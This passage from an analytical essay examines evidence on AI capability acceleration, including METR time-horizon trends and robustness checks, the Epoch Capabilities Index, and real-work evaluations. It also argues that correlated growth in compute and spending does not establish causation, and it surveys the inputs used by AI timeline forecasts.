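| Kinniment and colleagues | As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

Part of the measured acceleration comes from changes to the test. METR's January update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. That alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, while the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

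The growth rate of METR's time horizons still seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large equals about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

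Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Estimated difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a steady pace would therefore appear to speed up as their horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range. Horizons are now well beyond 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain the latest growth.

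Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI examined it alongside three other metrics and found a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

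Models look less impressive on tests closer to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful.

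Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, a 33-fold difference would amount to a delay of about a year and a half at METR's latest growth rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. If it continues to widen, performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks, and the fixed-delay argument fails.

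### Why matching trends don't show the cause

Compute, spending, staff, revenue and time horizons have all grown exponentially, so each correlates closely with the others. A close correlation between capex and time horizons would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen if capex stopped growing.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that higher spending caused the recent acceleration. Progress on Epoch AI's metrics sped up in 2024, but capex growth picked up only around the start of 2025, and chips take months to go from sale to use. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same pace while the time horizon's doubling time shortened. Steady growth in compute may have been necessary for this progress, but it doesn't explain why progress got faster.

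Reasoning models better explain the change in 2024. More recently, AI's own contribution to research may have become important. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this, though METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

More capable AI also leads to more spending. In the feedback loop that You and Bye describe, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and, in turn, better models. Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026, after its coding agents had improved, and the company then signed hundreds of billions of dollars of compute contracts. In this case, total spending grew partly because AI had already become more capable.

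### What timeline models use as inputs

The overcount affects only forecasts that start from total investment. InvestorPlace's newsletter, dcahn's calculation of the odds of artificial general intelligence, and GATE all start there. GATE models investment across the whole economy, though its purpose is to study the economic effects of automation.

Forecasts that focus on AI research usually start with inputs more specific to the labs than total spending. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* divides the world's chips among their users. The AI Futures Model uses the compute and staff of a leading developer. A METR researcher published a simplified version of that model that forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research, according to a February progress report by METR (2026). *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* projects capital and staff for each company, and finds that the number of employees grows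 about twofold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Warehouses and chips used for advertising don't inflate any of these inputs, although a lab's total compute still includes what it uses to serve its models to customers unless the forecast subtracts it.

Forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend don't use spending figures, so they can't overcount spending. But they assume that the trend's drivers will continue, including fourfold annual growth in the labs' compute. If the labs run out of chips to take from other users and their compute grows only 2.2-fold a year, compute's contribution to annual progress would fall by 43%, assuming logarithmic returns. Progress would then be slower than the extrapolated trend unless methods improved fast enough to compensate.
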